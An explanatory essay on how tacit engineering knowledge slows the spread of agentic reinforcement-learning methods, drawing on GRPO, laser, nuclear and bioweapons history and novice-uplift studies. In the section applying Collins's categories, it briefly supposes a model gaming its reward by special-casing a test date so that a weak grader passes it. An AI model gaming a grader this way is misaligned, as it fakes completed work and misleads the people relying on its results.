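# Tacit engineering knowledge and the spread of methods for training AI agents

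## What a training recipe contains and what tacit knowledge is

Tacit knowledge is know-how that has not been, or perhaps cannot be, put into words or symbols another person could follow. Sociologists of science use the idea to explain why laboratories with all the right documents still fail to build what the documents describe. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. Companies and universities publish a great deal about how they train agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Whether a reader can then train a comparable agent depends on how much of the engineers' skill those publications convey.

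### One cycle of training

Most of that skill concerns agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a software project has a bug that makes its date function reject 29 February. The person setting up the training run puts the project in an isolated virtual computer, along with a command line and a copy of the bug report. This simulated workplace is called the environment. The model reads the report, opens a file, changes a line, runs the code, gets an error message, changes another line and eventually stops. The record of one such attempt is called a rollout. A grader then scores the attempt. In this example, the grader is a set of tests that the model had no access to, and it returns a reward of 1 if every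 test passes and 0 otherwise.

*LoongSage* (2026) describes a framework (reusable software for the whole training loop) released by a team at the Chinese company Baidu. The framework divides each training step into four stages. First, the system sends a batch of tasks to the model and collects the rollouts. A filter then discards the unusable ones. Because it can do this only after the model has generated them, the system produces some spares in advance. Next, a controller matches the remaining rollouts to the current version of the weights. Finally, the training processors compute an update and send the new weights back to the machines that generate text.

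Inside each record, every token (a word or fragment of a word) carries labels. Tokens that came from a tool, such as the error message in the date example, are labeled zero so that training does not push the model to imitate them. Only the last token carries the reward. In the team's own run on software-engineering tasks, which used eight servers, the average reward rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, and each step (one adjustment of the weights) took between 4,100 and 5,300 seconds, or well over an hour.

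### The GRPO objective

Turning scores into an update takes a formula, and a common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without the second model. It has the first one attempt the same task several times and uses the average score as the yardstick. Training maximises

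$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U_1+U_2+\dots+U_G}{G}\right]$$

where $U_i$ is the average, over all the tokens of rollout $i$, of the per-token term

$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big)-\beta D_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\big]$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

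The symbols are less forbidding than they look.

- $\theta$ stands for the weights under training and $\theta_{old}$ for the weights that produced the rollouts. $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to a token.
- $q$ is the task, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tasks and over the rollouts the old model produces for them.
- $G$ is the number of rollouts per task, $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $o_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ everything before that token.
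- $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$. The advantage $\hat A_{i,t}$ measures how far that reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Every token in a rollout gets the same value.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ compares how likely the token is now with how likely it was when the old model wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.
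- $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, an earlier copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the leap-day bug and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token in a passing rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and every token in a failing one gets about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in passing rollouts more likely and those in failing rollouts less likely. Clipping limits these changes. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a passing rollout has already gone from probability 0.50 to 0.65, its ratio is 1.3. This is above the ceiling of 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't improve the objective. A passing rollout may also contain useless commands, and the update makes those more likely too. GRPO relies on comparing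 attempts at the same prompt to average this out, which is why, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, practitioners often run it with far more samples per prompt than other methods use.

Some later work changes the formula. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the drift penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based checker instead of the trained reward model used in DeepSeek's original version.

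### What reaches the page

A recipe is the full set of choices behind a trained model, including the data, algorithm, settings, software versions and order of the steps. A paper usually gives the starting model, the source and size of the data, the objective, a few settings and the benchmark scores. *DeepSeekMath*, a typical example, reports about 144,000 questions, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a $\beta$ of 0.04, 64 outputs per question of up to 1,024 tokens each, a batch size of 1,024 and a single update after each round of attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

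That list doesn't include a value for $\varepsilon$. The omission hardly matters in DeepSeek's own set-up, which makes one update per round. The model under training and the old model are then identical when the trainer computes the update, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. But a reader who wants to make four updates per round, because rollouts of a coding agent take much more compute than short answers to maths questions, has to find a value elsewhere.

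The formula itself also leaves smaller details unspecified. "Std" can mean dividing by $G$ or by $G-1$; in the example above, the second choice turns 1.73 into 1.62. If all eight attempts fail, the advantage is zero divided by zero, and a programmer has to decide how the code handles that. The formula was first used for plain written answers to maths questions, so it has no symbol for text that a tool produced. The zero label in *LoongSage* is one team's way of handling such text.

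Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Papers Don't Tell You* that scientists write papers for peers who share their background, and so leave out details that someone rebuilding the work would need. Their examples include which components the researchers took directly from earlier work and which they adapted, how they handled numerical stability, their training schedules, and the standard ways of preparing data.

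Two further omissions matter more in agentic training. One is the state of the software. While getting the software-engineering run to work, the LoongSage team found that the generating program and the training program stored one block of weights in the same shape but laid it out differently in memory. Every transfer between the two programs finished without reporting an error but scrambled the block's values. No hyperparameter (a setting the engineer chooses beforehand, such as the learning rate) records this mismatch, and the team concluded that hyperparameters alone cannot describe a reproducible recipe.

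The other omission is the record of failed attempts. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in the AI training newsletter Interconnects, describes how the research institute Ai2 made Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for the later stages of training. Over four to five months, the team evaluated about a thousand saved models, hundreds of them from its own experimental runs, and used between 100 and 600 processors throughout. A paper gives the combination that worked best, but the reasons for dropping the others are mostly known only to the people who were there.

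### Polanyi's face and Collins's three kinds

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, began his 1966 account of tacit knowledge with the example of recognizing a face. People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. The police Identikit of the time let a witness build a likeness from drawings of noses, mouths and hairlines, but it worked only because the witness could compare each drawing with a memory they had not put into words. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) quotes Polanyi's conclusion that "we can know more than we can tell".

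Polanyi's example groups together kinds of knowledge that are passed on in very different ways. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has spent his career among experimental physicists, sorted them into three kinds in a 2010 book and restated the scheme in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to his reviewers.

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear.
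- *Somatic* tacit knowledge sits in a trained body, like balance on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins's case is the master baker. Machines can take over a great deal of the work, but judging how far a loaf may stray and still be acceptable depends on standards that the baker shares with other people.

Collins holds that people could in principle spell out the first two kinds but, as far as anyone can now foresee, not collective knowledge. He also warns that all tacit knowledge feels alike to the person who lacks it. Someone stuck on a problem cannot tell whether they are missing a sentence that nobody bothered to write down or a competence that takes years among the right people to acquire.

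Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge do not apply equally to training agents. Somatic knowledge, which depends on the body, hardly matters because engineers work by typing. Li and colleagues use the word somatic for decisions that only become clear when someone runs the code and looks at the logs, but these are not somatic by Collins's test, because once made they can be written in a file. Collective knowledge fits better. Suppose the model "fixes" the leap-day bug by adding a special case for the one date in the bug report. Programmers would agree at once that this is not a fix, and they would agree about many other dodges without having listed them, but a grader that consists of a few tests may well give it full marks. The rest, including the choice of $G$ or $G-1$, the memory layout and the reasons for dropping a run, looks relational.

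### The laser that nobody built from the articles

The best-known evidence that such gaps can stop competent people comes from Collins's first study. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, called the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. The laboratory had been running it since 1968, but the work was classified. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later conducted interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

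None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, whether journal articles, preprints or internal reports, though several had tried. Laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Intermediaries who had not built the laser themselves were no help. Collins twice heard of people who had failed to learn from someone who had all the details but no laser of his own.

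One laboratory received the equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes but was also given the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and it could not make them. Meanwhile, a second British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. In another case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, but the builders could not have written this down because everyone then thought the inductance was unimportant.

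Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that the work was done but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

The study is small, and Collins did not claim that building from the literature was impossible. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in producing a more advanced version, so independent invention was clearly possible. Collins also chose a young field, where little of the craft had yet become part of ordinary training. The early articles were written to claim priority, so they are a poor test of how much a determined author could convey. A later article gave scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university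 set out to build from it, and began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. In 1974 Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

### Unwritten and unwritable

Collins came to read the laser study more narrowly than the many people who cite it as proof that skill cannot be passed on in writing. In his reply to the reviewers, he wrote that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational, meaning they needed contact with another builder only because nobody had written it down.

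The usual definitions of tacit knowledge blur the distinction between what cannot be written down and what has not been. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as what people can pass on in person but which "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The definition that Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used in their work on nuclear weapons, which Carrigan (2007) quotes in *Learning to build the bomb*, also covers both, with "perhaps cannot" in brackets. The distinction may not matter much in a study of how laboratories learn, since the effect on the day of the experiment is the same. It is crucial to a forecast, because know-how that cannot be written down spreads only when people move, while know-how that has merely not been written down can be copied for free once somebody with a motive writes it.

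Tacit knowledge does not have to be written out in prose to spread. Collins lists several ways in which a difficult experiment becomes routine, and one is a "turnkey" package that replaces the skill. This happened with the laser. Two Canadian firms bought rights to the design, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build one. Similarly, people who download a configuration file that already contains the right memory layout don't need the skill to work it out themselves.

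Unwritten knowledge can stay within one group for a long time. Physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals rang with exceptional purity when struck, and for about twenty years no Western group could match their measurements. A Glasgow team did so in June 1999, after a Russian colleague had worked in its laboratory for two separate weeks. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing know-how, because Western physicists also doubted the result and thought the Russian crystals might be special.

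### The argument

The strongest argument that tacit knowledge slows the spread of agent training applies even if all of that knowledge could be written down. An agentic recipe involves a very large number of choices, and a paper reports only a few of them. The missing choices matter, and mistakes in them are hard to see. Scrambled weights, for example, produce no error message, only a model that improves less than it should, so a follower does not know which question to ask. Finding out by experiment is slow when a single step takes over an hour and a project takes hundreds of runs. The people who have already made the mistakes work at a small number of companies, and they take their knowledge with them when they leave. Fewer groups can therefore do the work at any given moment than publication suggests, and by the time followers have caught up, the leaders have moved on. On this view, the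 lag gives developers and governments time to prepare for a capability before it becomes common.

People want the time mainly because of two abilities. The first is long unsupervised operation. Rewarding a model for finishing the leap-day repair without human help, and then for finishing jobs ten or a hundred times as long, is a direct way to produce a system that acts for hours with nobody checking. The second is cyber offence. The training loop works the same way for any subject, so a vulnerable server with a grader that checks whether the model broke in can be used as readily as a repository with a faulty date function. As more groups acquire these abilities, it becomes more likely that at least one of the groups is careless or malicious.

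The weak point of the argument is that its strongest version depends on the kind of know-how that is easiest to lose control of. The Interconnects article on Tülu 3 contains evidence for both sides. Its author remarks that the best employees hold a great deal of know-how, and estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating extensively documented work. This could mean that anyone without the documents needs ten times the resources. But the author also thinks two to four focused engineers could apply the Tülu approach now that Ai2 has written it down.

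## What weapons programmes show about know-how that resists writing

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the argument than a gas laser. Several governments that had a detailed design and gave the work the highest priority still needed years to produce a bomb. In 1995 the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded from this history that the world could, in a limited sense, lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted their article in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of his essays.

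The argument starts from the difference between a book and a skill. A book held in thousands of libraries will survive anything short of social collapse, but a skill disappears when the last people who practise it die without teaching anyone. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age craft of shaping flint, but they had to rediscover it and can't be sure they work the stone as their ancestors did. If designing a nuclear weapon also depends on skill, then after a pause of about two generations engineers might have all the documents and still have to invent the weapon again.

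To find out how much skill matters, MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the wartime work at Los Alamos, interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories about unclassified matters, and compared later programmes in other countries.

### From 43 people to 3,000

The physicists who planned Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, thought the hard part would be producing the nuclear material in factories elsewhere. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought putting the bomb together would be easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, wrote that about six physicists could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up the first plan for the laboratory, with room for 43 people, including five secretaries.

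Their confidence in the physics was reasonable. By April 1943 the basic idea of the bomb had been worked out, and the theorist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures. Yet less than three years after Manley's plan, the technical staff had about 3,000 people.

Most of the extra work was practical. The scientists had expected to get one of the main components from the army or navy, but neither made anything suitable, so the laboratory designed and tested its own. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling tiny samples. The physicists' approach to one central problem was too formal to help much until Geoffrey Taylor arrived from Britain with long experience of similar problems and a feel for what mattered. For weeks a group of women, many of them scientists' wives, worked through the arithmetic on mechanical calculators, each doing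 one kind of operation. The founders had imagined something like a university physics department, but the laboratory had become a large organisation in which most recruits had one narrow job.

This history shows that published physics wasn't enough to make a bomb. It is weaker evidence that the rest was tacit, because the physicists might have lacked written knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the record suggests the missing knowledge was tacit, but they call this conclusion tentative because the historians they relied on had not set out to answer that question.

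### What the designers meant by judgement

By the late 1980s, weapons designers worked with computer programs, which they called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines each. The interviewees insisted that even these codes, which seemed to put the field's knowledge in writing, could not replace an experienced designer.

A code contains approximations that somebody has to choose. Designers checked each code against the results of earlier nuclear tests and adjusted it until the two agreed. They thought a new prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. The tests couldn't show why, because each one mostly produced a single combined result, and measuring instruments inside the device would have stopped it from working. Several models might therefore fit the same test, and any of them could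 fail badly under other conditions.

Nuclear weapons designers used the word "judgement" for their sense of which parts of a computer code to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One of them tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but could not. "It's too dynamic," he told MacKenzie and Spinardi. A newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and no more than eighty at the peak in the mid-1970s. Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. Most proposals never reached a test.

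The factories also could not rely on documentation alone, because it was never exact enough to guarantee that two batches would come out the same. Suppliers went out of business, and replacement materials were not quite equivalent. Workers learned to make up for what the specifications left out. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, factory staff asked the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, the Livermore laboratory in California was answering between 150 and 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

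Many of the interviewees had a motive for stressing judgement. They opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that only testing could keep their skills alive was a good argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who supported a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and that the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes, did not claim that codes were sufficient.

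A second doubt, harder to answer, is that nearly all these designers had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, which leave little margin for error, whereas a basic weapon leaves more. Their testimony is therefore better evidence about what it takes to stay at the frontier of a field than about what it takes to enter it.

### Doing the work again

Later programmes give more direct evidence about newcomers. If documents were enough, a country with the right documents and materials should have been able to move much faster than the Americans had. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

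| Programme | Start and first test | What it had from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 to 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 to 1949 | A detailed description and diagram from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 to 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 to 1960 | Scientists who had worked on wartime nuclear materials, though not on the weapon |
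| China | about 1955 to 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and limited information on design |

The Soviet description came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos as a member of the British team. The Soviet designers decided it was safer to copy the American weapon than to finish their own. When Yuli Khariton, who led them, requested 70 people for the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

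The British had Fuchs himself and his colleagues, but they had left their written records at Los Alamos. The returning scientists compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' laborious work. They could list the parts of the bomb clearly but were much less sure how to make them, because the twenty-odd members of the group had not seen every part of the laboratory. An early plan for British atomic research called for fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 more than 5,000 people worked in the programme, over 1,000 of them on the weapon. The British also worried about the safety of the American procedure and changed the design, so their bomb was not an exact copy.

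Staff of China's weapons programme remembered their Soviet advisers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Pakistan reportedly received the complete design of a tested Chinese weapon and still took several years to master it. An American official remarked that having a detailed design doesn't guarantee success on the first try.

The United States provides a comparison within one country. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests failed in 1953, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. A third test in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory had no success until 1955. But some of these problems arose because Livermore had chosen to try new designs instead of copying those of Los Alamos.

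Three facts weaken the case for the importance of tacit knowledge. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme succeeded with its first test, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the know-how belonged to a few individuals. The years in the table also include building the factories that produced the nuclear material, so the time needed for design alone is unknown. And three of the four countries that went on to build hydrogen bombs moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge matters more for the first step than for later ones.

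Carrigan found that the successful countries acquired the skill by educating their own scientists, sending some of them to foreign laboratories, often under a civilian energy programme, and then bringing them home. They almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American government laboratory. Learning at home was slower. Iran had plenty of written information about the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but many of its machines destroyed themselves, and the engineers took some time to discover that the technicians had been assembling them without gloves. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, because someone who knew could have told them in one sentence and saved them weeks.

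Countries can now buy computers, software and precision machines that the first programmes had to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to test whether this equipment makes the older know-how obsolete, because international inspectors examined its programme closely after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had money, a thorough collection of the literature, relevant computer programs and equipment from companies in at least seven countries. It had worked on a weapon since the mid-1970s but did not have one by 1991. One analysis they cite called the lack of skilled personnel the programme's "Achilles heel". An Israeli air raid had also disabled Iraq's reactor in 1981, so missing skill explains only part of the delay.

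### In what sense a weapon could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that a sufficiently long break would make nuclear arsenals considerably harder to rebuild, even with detailed records. They compare tacit knowledge to friction because it slows a programme down. If the new builders also had to produce their own nuclear material, other countries might detect the slowed work before it was finished.

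They give three reasons not to push the conclusion too far.

- People would still know that the weapon is possible. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments had doubted that it was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. Later programmes started without that doubt and could also concentrate on one approach.
- Related industries keep much of the skill alive. Civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work both employ people with useful experience.
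- Every documented programme aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so a group that wanted only a crude weapon might find a shorter route. In a newspaper version of the argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, wrote that nothing in their research excluded this, and that South Africa had to some extent taken such short cuts.

Evidence from large state programmes shows little about the minimum a small group would need to build a weapon. This limits the whole argument, because small groups are the case people worry about most. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore treat tacit knowledge as one part of a policy that also needs control of nuclear materials and governments that no longer want the weapons. Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at York, has since widened the idea. His *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes disarmament as the "unmaking"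 of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, in which the erosion of tacit knowledge is one process among several.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that the weapons states might lose the skill by accident once they stopped testing. During an earlier three-year pause in US testing, which began in 1958, some staff came to trust the codes more and more, especially after senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons.

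American testing ended again in 1992. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, designers at Livermore later expressed great confidence in the stockpile, based on laboratory experiments, supercomputer codes and their agreement with one another. They may be right, since both the experiments and the codes improved enormously. But confidence also rose during the earlier pause in testing, so confidence alone does not show that the skill survived.

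### What a missing skill does to a programme

Critics of the uninvention argument mostly accept that tacit knowledge exists but disagree about what it is. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has proposed a transactional view, in which tacit knowledge is more a feature of the dealings between people than something stored in experts' heads. On this view, the same instructions may be complete for one reader and useless to another, and a skill can stop being tacit when the people or tools around it change.

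*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Michael Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives an example of tacit skill being built into a machine. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked in a laboratory only if one technician there had "golden hands". Manufacturers later put the method into a machine, and a new user now needs only to learn the machine. Particle accelerators followed a similar course. In the 1930s, the Berkeley group published many papers, but physicists elsewhere could not build an accelerator without help from somebody who had worked with the inventor at Berkeley. Companies can now buy one for industrial use.

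Dennis also explains why countries with the same documents can progress at different speeds. Nobody at Los Alamos started with experience of bombs, but American experimental physicists had grown up building their own radios and shared a knowledge of soldering, fault-finding and circuit diagrams. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it.

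He concludes that a country without the tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, spend more and take longer, but that a determined country with money and a civil nuclear industry will be difficult to stop. This is a weaker claim than that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. He calls missing know-how a "show slower", which is valuable because it gives other governments time to act.

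The evidence best fits the view that missing tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme but usually does not stop it. Most countries that made a determined effort to build the bomb eventually succeeded, though some took three times as long as the United States. The nuclear record is a poor guide to how long the delay lasts, because we cannot separate the time lost to missing skill from the time spent building factories.

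### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far an outsider could get in designing a nuclear weapon by reading. The name came from the worry that an unknown number of further countries would soon have the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation in Washington, has reconstructed the experiment's history from declassified documents. Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon that would give a small nation real influence abroad. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

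The rules were meant to keep the laboratory's own skill out of the experiment. The three could use only open literature and unclassified technical support, including computer time. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the wrong track. The managers evidently believed that colleagues pass on a great deal of know-how without words.

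The physicists chose the harder of the two basic types of weapon, partly because it was the more interesting problem. The laboratory's reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The work took about three person-years over three calendar years, and in April 1967 the team submitted a final design for a hypothetical test. Its members believed the design would work without a real test. A State Department notice called the design workable, and Dobson later recalled James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, telling him that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

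The surviving evidence from the Nth Country Experiment does not clearly show whether the team's bomb design was a success or a failure. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the experiment does not justify the common claim that anyone can design a bomb. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points out that censors removed the parts of the declassified report in which the reviewers judged the design. The remaining sentences are unenthusiastic. Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the team's figures, and the reviewers thought the team's confidence in the result was unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the weapon would have worked less well than its designers believed.

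Even a clear success would have shown only that capable people could get from the published literature to a paper design. The experiment assumed everything that comes after, including a reactor, processing plants, workshops and several hundred employees. Nobody had to make a component, train a workforce or find out why a part had failed, which was the work of most of the 3,000 people at Los Alamos.

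Unlike the wartime scientists, the team also knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of later publications to read. Asked whether any three physicists would have done as well, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The experiment is still a serious objection to strong claims about secrecy and design. Three beginners with a library made far more progress than one would expect if weapons design could not be learned from writing. But the library gave them no way to find out when they were wrong, and they had no tests, experienced colleagues or failed components to learn from. A developer trying to catch up in AI may have this kind of feedback, because whoever pays for a training run can see its results.

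### Skill in biological weapons programmes

Two scholars have argued that biological weapons programmes failed or fell short for reasons that could not be learned from a list of materials. The work looks easier to copy because the materials reproduce and the equipment is found in ordinary laboratories.

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel criticises American intelligence analysts for counting materials and technologies while neglecting the people who have to make them work. One of her cases is a laboratory in New York state that announced in 2002 that it had made poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence. Vogel found that the work depended on practical skills the laboratory had built up over years, although many commentators had taken the announcement to mean that anyone with the sequence could do the same.

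In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley looks at how organisations use such skills once they have them. She compares the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller ones, including that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. In her account, money and trained scientists were not enough where managers kept teams apart, punished bad news or changed plans for political reasons. Secrecy meant to hide a programme from outsiders was especially damaging because it also stopped colleagues from learning from one another's mistakes.

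Both scholars rely on case studies of secret programmes, and researchers know most about the ones that ended or were exposed. Each failure also had several causes, so a lack of skill may not have been the decisive one.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. They conclude that the elements of success in such projects can be put into words. They also questioned three language models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from commercially obtained synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate.

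Their argument is a good one against the claim that the necessary knowledge cannot be written down, but it is weaker as a prediction of how many people would succeed. The Norwegian is one man, known because he succeeded, and his case cannot be used to estimate how many others tried and gave up. The conversations with the models tested whether the instructions were correct, while Vogel is concerned with what happens when an inexperienced person follows correct instructions in a laboratory.

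### Novices with and without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 that addressed that concern directly. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

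Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from a genetic sequence. The organisers gave them objectives and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no protocols. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Success meant completing the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. Chance could easily produce that difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished,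 the results are consistent with both no benefit and a doubling.

The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. So AI helped people start and get further, but eight weeks was rarely long enough to finish.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, as one would expect if they needed to see how the work is done. Errors in the models' explicit knowledge were also an obstacle. In the task that involved copying DNA, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong supplies. A better model could correct these errors. The models in the trial are well over a year old, so its results don't show the limit of what current models can do.

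Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems at a computer instead of in a laboratory. Some of the problems took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had also answered four of the question sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

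The size of that effect is somewhat uncertain. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the longer computing tasks. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Participants also knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The contrast with the laboratory trial is nevertheless large, and both studies used models from roughly the same period. One study measured accuracy and the other measured completion, so the difference between their results does not give the value of manual skill. Still, as Collins's distinction would predict, AI helped a great deal when people had to produce an answer on a screen and much less when they had to carry it out by hand. Training an AI agent involves no laboratory bench work, so the study of computer-based tasks is the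 closer comparison.

### A checklist for software

Five features made know-how slow to spread in these programmes. Each can be checked against the training of AI agents to see how far the comparison holds.

- *Hands-on skill.* In one step of weapons production, engineers tried several instruments for judging whether a surface was clean, and none matched the human eye. For agent training, the thing to find out is whether engineers notice anything in a run that they cannot describe or turn into an automatic check.
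- *Rare materials.* The first plutonium cost around a billion dollars at 1940s prices, so Los Alamos spent almost without limit on reducing the risk of wasting it. The nearest equivalent is computing power. What matters is how much a follower needs for a useful result, and whether anyone with money can rent it.
- *Slow and costly tests.* Expense and politics limited the number of nuclear tests, and each one destroyed most of the evidence about what had happened inside the weapon. A training run leaves a record that engineers can examine line by line, but a large one still takes time and money. A follower's progress depends on how many attempts are affordable and on how clearly a failed one points to its cause.
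- *Secrecy.* In 1946 an American law cut the British off from colleagues they had worked beside a year earlier. AI companies also keep secrets, though other organisations publish their methods and code. The test is whether somebody outside the leading companies has released a version that works.
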